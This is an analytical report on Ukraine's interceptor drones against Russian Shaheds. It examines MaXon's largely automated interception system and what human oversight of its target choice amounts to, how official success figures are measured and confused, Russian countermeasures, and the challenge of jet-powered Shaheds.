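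AI assistance was also rare in interceptions. SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, but by June 2026 it had counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds since November, among thousands of interceptions overall. Even 90 such strikes would be 3 per cent of the 3,000 interceptions that Levytska had credited to the P1-Sun by April.

On 8 June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a system that automated 95 per cent of the work of intercepting a Shahed. MaXon, a member of Brave1, developed the system. A unit of the 12th Special Forces Group had tested it in combat in the Kharkiv region, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* (2026). The first confirmed interceptions probably took place before the announcement, although DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, dates them to the same day. Brave1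 had described the system on 22 May, and it had already passed its combat trials, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*.

### What the 95 per cent measures

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that the technology automates 95 per cent of the full cycle "from launching the drone" to destroying the target. This figure excludes detection, which happens before launch. The ministry did not explain how it calculated the figure.

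Measured by time, 95 per cent automation is easy to reach, because an operator who is busy for 30 seconds of a ten-minute flight leaves 95 per cent of it to software. Measured by stage, the figure is much lower. Of the seven stages in the table, the operator has a part in the choice of target, the launch, the start of the flight and the option to cancel. The percentage also counts every part of the work equally, although choosing the target takes seconds and matters more than minutes of level flight.

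Defence Blog gives a different version, taken from Defender Media's reporting on MaXon. It says "90 to 95 percent" of interceptions in the Kharkiv test were autonomous, with pilots making only minor corrections. This could mean that up to one interception in ten needed manual help, or that pilots briefly used the controls in most of them. Either way, someone who could fly the interceptor was on hand. Fedorov's description of the operator's part as "one click", quoted in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, leaves out those corrections and the separate launch command. The test supports the claim that the system needs much less piloting, but it does not yet show that a crew can do without a pilot.

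The 95 per cent figure for MaXon's system is the share of the flight that is automated, not the share of targets it hits. It is easy to confuse with a figure for Merops, a different interceptor made by a company Eric Schmidt founded. DroneXL reports that Merops hits 95 per cent of its targets once a pilot has brought it within sight of them. MaXon claimed several confirmed kills but did not say how many attempts they took.

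Fedorov said that such technology allowed "a faster response to massive attacks", but razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* reported that the recorded trials involved single targets and that nobody had publicly confirmed how the system behaves against dozens of Shaheds at once. No later results for the system appear to have been published by early December 2026.

The same article repeats an estimate by MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, that 20 to 25 systems could in theory protect all of Kyiv. The estimate seems to date from August 2025, when, according to dev.ua's *A Ukrainian defense tech manufacturer has raised $300,000* (2025), MaXon was still working on air-to-air interception. Applying it to the 2026 design would require a new calculation.

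Fedorov's estimate of a "matter of years" therefore still held in June 2026. In eleven months Ukraine had gone from help with targeting to software that could fly most of an interception. The software could do this for only one kind of target, and a person had to pick the target first.

### Whether a human is in the loop

Brave1 says the MaXon system keeps a "human in the loop" because the operator can cancel the attack at any moment. The phrase covers quite different arrangements. As The New York Times describes it, a trained person must assess and approve every target, and ideally can also abort a single strike or shut the whole system down. Airbus' *Bird of Prey* (2026) describes two set-ups for the European manufacturer's own interceptor. In the first, the operator must grant permission to attack. The second is looser, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, even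 if the operator is simply distracted.

MaXon's system meets the stricter standard for approval, since no attack begins until the operator selects a target. It is weaker on assessment, because the operator picks the target from radar data before the interceptor is close enough to recognise it, and the software identifies the object as a Shahed only later. A P1-Sun pilot sees the target's shape before ordering the strike. With MaXon, the operator can correct a mistaken recognition only by cancelling the attack, which is of little use without a clear picture from the interceptor and enough time to react. Brave1's published description covers neither the picture nor the reaction time.

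If the software mistakes a decoy for a Shahed, Ukraine loses an interceptor worth about $3,500, whereas mistaking a Ukrainian aircraft for one could kill the crew. Ukraine also flies long-range attack drones, which Fedorov has called "our Shahed analogs", and software that identifies targets by appearance could confuse them with Shaheds if they look similar. Machine vision has failed in combat before. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Such errors may be rarer in air defence, because a drone in open sky has less around it to confuse a camera.

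Software that looks only for Shaheds can provide a second check on the operator's choice of target, because it may fail to lock onto a friendly aircraft picked by mistake. Ukrainian drone crews also plan their flights in Delta, the military's shared situational-awareness system, partly to avoid friendly fire. But these safeguards need accurate data on where friendly aircraft are, and an operator with time to use it.

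A mass attack leaves the operator less time for each decision. MaXon wants one operator to run launch stations in several places from a post tens or hundreds of kilometres away. Kyiv Post's *US-based Fund Invests in Ukrainian Anti-Drone Solutions Developer MaXon* describes parallel control of several interceptors as an existing capability, but Solntsev presented it to Defender Media as a direction for research. In June 2026 pilots were still flying one mission at a time. An operator with ten interceptors closing on their targets within the same minute would have six seconds to check each one. The operator could still cancel any of the attacks, but would probably trust the software with most of them.

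SkyFall is testing a system that launches interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack. DroneXL (2026) asks what will happen to human approval when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can authorise attacks on them one by one, a question nobody had answered on the record. Company officials and commanders told the New York Times that a person should confirm each kill, though by then the technology no longer required this and the limit was an ethical one.

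The ethical objection to autonomous target selection is weaker for Shaheds than for most targets, because they carry no crew. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots Campaign has called such selection "a moral line that should not be crossed" out of concern for human rights and the protection of civilians, but letting a Shahed through also endangers civilians. The stronger worry is that the technology will spread to other uses. At the demonstration of the P1-Sun, SkyFall also tested software that picked out a person on the ground and waited for the pilot's order.

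The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the MaXon system in its monitor of harm involving artificial intelligence. The machine-written entry, *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs*, classes the case as an "AI Incident" because the software helped to destroy enemy drones, not because anything malfunctioned. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view, and it overstates the drones' autonomy by describing them as detecting Shaheds by themselves. According to the ministry, the operator follows the targets and chooses one.

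In October 2026, Fedorov presented an interceptor for jet-powered Shaheds that had just scored its first kills. His team wants to make it fully autonomous, so that it detects and intercepts Russian drones without an operator, according to *Федоров розповів про новий український перехоплювач, який збив дві реактивні "Герані-5"* (InternetUA, 2026). The operator would then no longer choose the target, the only decision that the MaXon design leaves to a person. An operator might still be able to cancel an interception, but jet-powered Shaheds leave little time to do so. Faster drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

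## How well interceptor drones have worked, and against which drones

Ukrainian officials measure interceptors' performance in three ways, which press reports often confuse. The success rate is the share of interceptor flights against a target that destroy it. The share of kills is the proportion of all downed Shaheds that were brought down by interceptors rather than by guns, missiles, aircraft or jamming. The overall interception rate is the share of all launched drones that air defences of any kind stop, and it is the only one of the three measures that shows how many drones get through.

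Interceptors' share of kills can rise without making Ukraine's cities any safer. Suppose Russia launches 1,000 Shaheds in each of two months, and Ukraine downs 800 each month. Interceptors account for 200 of the kills in the first month and 400 in the second, because crews used them in place of guns and missiles. Their share doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, and Ukraine may have saved many missiles, but 200 Shaheds still get through each month.

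### The official figures

An early claim that interceptors destroyed dozens of Shaheds in one attack in June 2025 fits none of these measures, because it doesn't include how many drones Russia launched or how many interceptors Ukraine flew. The later figures are easier to classify. The last figure in the table is Fedorov's, from a May 2026 briefing that Ukrinform covered in *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*.

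| Date | Figure | Measure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 9 of 16 (56%) | Share of kills | 7th Air Assault Corps | Shaheds downed in the corps' area |
| January 2026 | Over 60% | Success rate | National Security and Defense Council | "Missions", with no definition |
| February 2026 | Over 70% | Share of kills | Oleksandr Syrskyi, commander-in-chief | Shaheds downed around Kyiv |
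| February 2026 | One in three | Share of kills | Air force | All aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine |
| February 2026 | About 24% | Kills per sortie | Calculated from Syrskyi's totals | All interceptor sorties, against drones of various types |
| May 2026 | Doubled in four months | Share of kills | Fedorov | Downed Shaheds, with no starting share |

Interceptors made 9 of the corps' 16 kills. Their success rate can't be calculated from that figure, because the corps did not report how many interceptors its crews launched or how many Shaheds crossed its area. The sample is also so small that two more kills by gun crews would have cut the interceptors' share to half.

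The official success rate is over 60 per cent, but Syrskyi's totals for February were 6,300 sorties and a little over 1,500 drones destroyed, or about one for every four sorties. These figures can both be true, because crews launch on a radar contact and do not always find the drone, and they sometimes send two or three interceptors after one target. A rate that leaves out such flights will be much higher. Euromaidan Press's figures for the summer of 2025 showed the same gap. The lower rate is the better one for working out how many interceptors and crews a city needs. A photo caption in Kasapoğlu (2026), a situation report from the Hudson Institute in Washington, puts the average at 70 per cent and some AI-assisted units at up to 95 per cent, but gives no source for either number.

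The air force's "one in three" figure is plausible. If 1,500 kills were a third of the total, Ukraine destroyed about 4,500 targets in February. Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones that month, according to Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS, 2026), so the 4,500 would probably include few reconnaissance drones. If many of the 1,500 were reconnaissance drones, interceptors accounted for less than a third of the Shaheds and decoys destroyed. Syrskyi's 70 per cent figure applies only to Kyiv.

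Fedorov said that the interceptors' share of kills had doubled. Ukrinform's headline presents this as a doubling of the overall interception rate, which is impossible because that rate was already 80.2 per cent in December. He added that Russian launches had meanwhile increased "by 35% monthly", but Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine developing new low-cost way to down Russian Shahed-type drones* (2026), covering the same briefing, reports that attacks grew by 35 per cent over the whole period.

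| Month | Drones launched | Change on previous month | Drones that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | −6% | 987 |
| January 2026 | 4,442 | −13% | 750 |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | +14% | – |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | +28% | about 650 |
| April 2026 | about 6,500 | +1% | – |
| May 2026 | about 8,150 | +25% | about 650 |

The launch counts come from Anokhin for December, KAS for January and February, the Polish state research centre OSW (2026) for March, and The Insider for April and May. KAS also counted the drones that got through in December and January. The March and May figures for drones that got through are calculated from the reported share stopped, which was almost 90 per cent in March and about 92 per cent in May.

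Launches did not grow by 35 per cent in any month. At that monthly pace, they would have reached about 17,000 in April. April's actual total was 27 per cent higher than December's and 46 per cent higher than January's, so the Kyiv Independent's version is close to the recorded figures, unlike Ukrinform's.

The last column is better evidence for Fedorov than his own claim. It shows that between December and May Russia launched more drones but fewer got through, which a higher share of kills would not show by itself. Interceptors very likely contributed. *A war of drones*, a data analysis by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) for the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March. But Fedorov was also making other changes. He told the May briefing that the air force reviewed every large attack, examined why some targets had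 got through, and reorganised its gun crews, jamming and regional commands in response. Nobody has published figures that separate the effect of the interceptors from that of the other changes.

### What video can confirm

Most of these figures come from officials, units and manufacturers, all of whom benefit if the interceptors succeed. Units also have a material reason to report kills, because the Army of Drones Bonus scheme rewards them with "e-points".

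The programme's main safeguard is video. In its results for April 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) said that all the strikes it counted, which were against Russian soldiers, had been verified by video. Video also suits interceptors, since each carries a camera that films the approach. A reviewer can see that there was a target and usually what kind it was, and can catch a unit that submits the same kill twice.

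Videos of kills can't establish a success rate, even if every one is genuine, because crews earn nothing for a miss and have no reason to submit the recording. When an interceptor rams its target, its video also cuts out on impact, so the reviewer may need a second camera or the wreckage to be sure that the Shahed fell. Nor can a recording show whether a gun crew further along the route would have stopped the same drone anyway.

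Manufacturers' totals also call for caution. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026) credits the Bullet, an interceptor from General Cherry, with all 1,200 kills in the month to 27 November. That would equal about a quarter of the Shaheds Ukraine destroyed in October. The figure is possible for one of the country's most widely used models, but judging it requires knowing whether the 1,200 include decoys.

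### What outside analysts found

Researchers outside the Ukrainian government have mostly measured the overall interception rate, generally starting from the air force's daily reports. Their work is therefore more a check on how officials interpret the figures than on whether the figures are accurate.

The hit rate depends on whether decoys are counted among the launches. Anokhin, writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, counted 886 hits in December 2025, or 17 per cent of all launches. If every hit came from a strike drone, that is about 29 per cent of the 3,065 strike drones launched. The true rate for Shaheds is probably between the two, because some of the drones that got through will have been decoys. In his table, hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches in every month, so a "hit" seems to mean any drone that Ukraine did not report stopping. KAS gives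 a higher count of 987 hits for the same month.

Anokhin also found that hit rates tended to be lowest in the largest attacks, falling to about 5 per cent in some, while they could reach 40 or 50 per cent in attacks by 100 to 200 drones. He attributes Russia's successes partly to short routes to targets near the border or the front, and partly to antennas that resist jamming and cameras that let Russian operators steer the drones in flight. Short routes are particularly hard for interceptors because fewer crews get a chance at each drone.

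CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* puts the hit rate of Russian drones in 2025 at 15 to 20 per cent, close to Anokhin's figure for all launches. A later CSIS commentary, *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, says Ukraine often intercepts Shaheds more than 85 per cent of the time. Neither figure isolates the effect of interceptor drones. According to KAS, the overall interception rate fell from 98 per cent in February 2025 to 80 per cent in October, while Ukraine was bringing interceptors into service. Monthly launches rose by more than a third over the same period and the Russian drones flew higher, so the decline does not mean that interceptors failed. They were at first compensating for a 	drop in the effectiveness of Ukraine's defences.

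Justin Bronk of RUSI gives more of the credit to the whole short-range layer, which he found was stopping most Gerans by July 2026. His report, as summarised in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026), also credits fighter aircraft with shooting down well over 2,500 Gerans and Gerberas. He thinks Ukraine cannot keep that up, because the flying hours are wearing out its F-16s. If interceptors took over those kills, their share would rise but the number of drones getting through might not change, much as in the invented example.

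Official totals also mix targets of very different difficulty. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys, 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 1,104 reconnaissance drones destroyed in October 2026. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives the General Staff's separate count of 4,859 destroyed Shaheds of both kinds. Subtracting the jet-powered Shaheds from that count leaves about 2,170 propeller-driven ones, so the other 2,280 or so drones in the ministry's first group, roughly half, were decoys.

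### Conditions for success and Russian countermeasures

The head of drone operations at Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit, told Military Times, "We just need better radar." A pilot sees only what the interceptor's camera shows, and without radar has little chance of finding a small drone at night. He also said that batteries run down faster in the cold and that crews tire on overnight shifts. Russian jamming can cut the control link or the video, so his unit builds interceptors with its own radio systems. Bad weather makes interception harder still, as MaXon's trials showed.

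In an article Naharnet published, Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, calls cheap interceptors a "cornerstone" of modern defence against drones. But he warns that "it would be a mistake to see them as a silver bullet", because they depend on sensors, fast command and control and skilled operators. In February, interceptors destroyed over 70 per cent of the Shaheds downed around Kyiv and about a third of all aerial targets downed nationwide. The two figures count different targets, but the gap supports his point, since one would expect it if the capital had more radars and better crews.

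Russia has also been adapting its drones to the interceptors. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the defence ministry, reported in January 2026 that some carried rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the interceptor's camera and that others carried air-to-air missiles. In late 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) described receivers that detect the strong signal of an approaching interceptor, make the drone swerve automatically and jam the interceptor's video. Russia had put them on most of its Supercam reconnaissance drones. ISW did not report them on Shaheds, but it did report a Gerbera with two cameras for spotting interceptors. Jamming should affect an interceptor with terminal guidance less, since it no longer needs the pilot's picture in the last stretch, but a sudden turn could still make it miss.

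Russia also changed its tactics. In late August 2026 it began sending small waves of drones at Kyiv and other cities every 30 to 60 minutes around the clock, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Arms Trends in Ukraine*. Crews can rest after a single mass raid, but not under this pattern. Bondar (2026), in a study of the Geran for CSIS, found that Russia tests changes in combat and standardises the successful ones within weeks. A success rate from February may therefore not hold in November.

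### Jet-powered Shaheds

Russia's most effective countermeasure has been to use faster, jet-powered Shaheds. It launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues, and about 2,800 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. The gap between the number of drones launched and the number stopped began to widen again in June.

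A propeller-driven Shahed flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes seven and a half minutes to cover 25 kilometres, roughly the range of a Sting interceptor. A jet-powered one flying at 500 kilometres an hour takes three minutes. In that time the crew has to identify the target, launch the interceptor and get it to altitude. A Sting flies at a little over 300 kilometres an hour, too slow to catch a jet-powered Shahed from behind, but it can meet one head-on. Anokhin noted reports of Stings downing jet-powered Shaheds as early as 2025. In a head-on approach the two would close at about 800 kilometres an hour, so a pilot who first saw the target a kilometre away would have four or five seconds to hit it.

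In October, air defence of all kinds stopped 66 per cent of jet-powered Shaheds and 89 per cent of conventional ones, according to the General Staff. Given the ministry's count of 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds destroyed, the 66 per cent rate implies that Russia launched about 4,100 of them and that about 1,400 got through. About 1,600 Shaheds of both types got through, well over twice the number of drones of every kind that did so in March or May. Ukraine's defence did as well against conventional Shaheds as it had in the spring, so nearly all of the deterioration came from the jet-powered ones.

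Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leadership for failing to anticipate the threat from jet-powered Shaheds. That criticism is only partly fair to Fedorov. He announced grants for interceptors faster than 450 kilometres an hour in December 2025, and in May he warned journalists about jet-powered Shaheds flying at up to 600. He recognised the threat early, but the weapons were not ready when it grew. In July a spokesperson for SkyFall, an interceptor manufacturer, told Breaking Defense that existing interceptors were insufficient against jet-powered drones.

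One of the weapons Fedorov backed in May was a cheap interceptor missile. He said that prototypes were in testing and that Ukraine would raise production "tenfold" and build up stocks for autumn and winter. Brave1's competition rules cap the cost of a launch at $20,000 to $25,000, its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, explained in an interview reported in LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026). A jet-powered Shahed costs $100,000 to $150,000. Even in the least favourable case, a $25,000 missile against a $100,000 drone, each kill costs less than the drone if more than one in four missiles hits.

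The timetable was the weaker part of the plan. Brave1 signed the latest contracts in January 2026 and gave the companies 12 to 18 months, so those missiles are due between January and July 2027, too late for most of the winter for which Fedorov wanted them. Rocket fuel and seeker heads were the bottlenecks, because Ukraine had one supplier for some components and none for others. Early results were promising but very few. By mid-August soldiers had used one Brave1-funded system to shoot down four Banderols, which are small Russian cruise missiles.

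Brave1 was also funding four approaches to a faster interceptor drone:

- **Turbojet interceptors** use an engine like a cruise missile's, which costs $5,000 to $8,000, more than a whole interceptor of the ordinary kind.
- **Impeller interceptors** drive an enclosed fan with an electric motor, at $500 to $1,000.
- **Racing quadcopters** are electric and exceed 450 kilometres an hour.
- **Head-on systems**, which six companies are developing, avoid the chase altogether.

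The first results came in September. Ukraine's security service hit Geran-5s, a jet-powered type, twice on the 19th, and Beskrestnov said the jet interceptor worked and was ready for refinement, according to UNN. Safronov (2026) reports in *1020th Regiment Interceptor Drone Destroyed Geran-5 at a Speed of 425 km/h* that an air-defence regiment destroyed another at that speed.

On 12 October, Fedorov announced an interceptor he had developed with soldiers, engineers and Pavlo Yelizarov, the founder of Lasar's Group. In a post reported by InternetUA, he said crews from Lasar's Group had flown the combat trials and within a few days shot down two Geran-5s heading for Kyiv. He published video of the kills and said the first came just a month after development began. He said the team was increasing production and planned to protect more cities.

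Fedorov has a direct stake in this interceptor because his private-sector team makes it and is developing other air-defence technology. The trials were not independent either, because Yelizarov is linked to the unit that ran them. The video is decent evidence that the interceptor can catch a Geran-5, but Fedorov did not say how many attempts the two kills took, so the success rate is unknown. Other Ukrainian interceptors had already downed the same type three weeks earlier, and his is one of several candidates. In August, Yevhen Khmara, the defence minister since the summer, spoke of four potential interceptors for jet-powered Shaheds.

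Manufacturers' speed claims are hard to rely on. In November the German-Ukrainian SPYS interceptor downed a new version of the Geran-5 in combat trials, according to its maker, on the same day that reports appeared of its 520-kilometre-an-hour record. Vivdych (2026), in *German-Ukrainian SPYS interceptor downs Russia's new K5-K jet Geran in combat trials*, points out that the maker's speed figures keep changing. Russia is also moving the Geran-5's engine inside the fuselage to push it past 600 or 700 kilometres an hour, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Racing to Make Geran-5 Too Fast for Ukraine's Drone Interceptors*. An interceptor that catches today's model at 430 kilometres an hour would then be too slow.

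Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered Shaheds had partly recovered by late November. In the week of 22 to 28 November Russia launched 1,126 of them, almost 60 per cent of all its drones, and Ukraine shot down 871, or 77 per cent, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). It stopped 91 per cent of the rest. About 70 of those other drones got through, compared with 255 jet-powered ones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. One week's result does not establish a trend, since the air force reported a record 84 per cent for jets on 30 September, but the October average was 66. Fighters, helicopters and missiles also shoot down jet-powered Shaheds, and the General Staff's weekly figures do not show how many of the 871 were shot down by interceptor drones.
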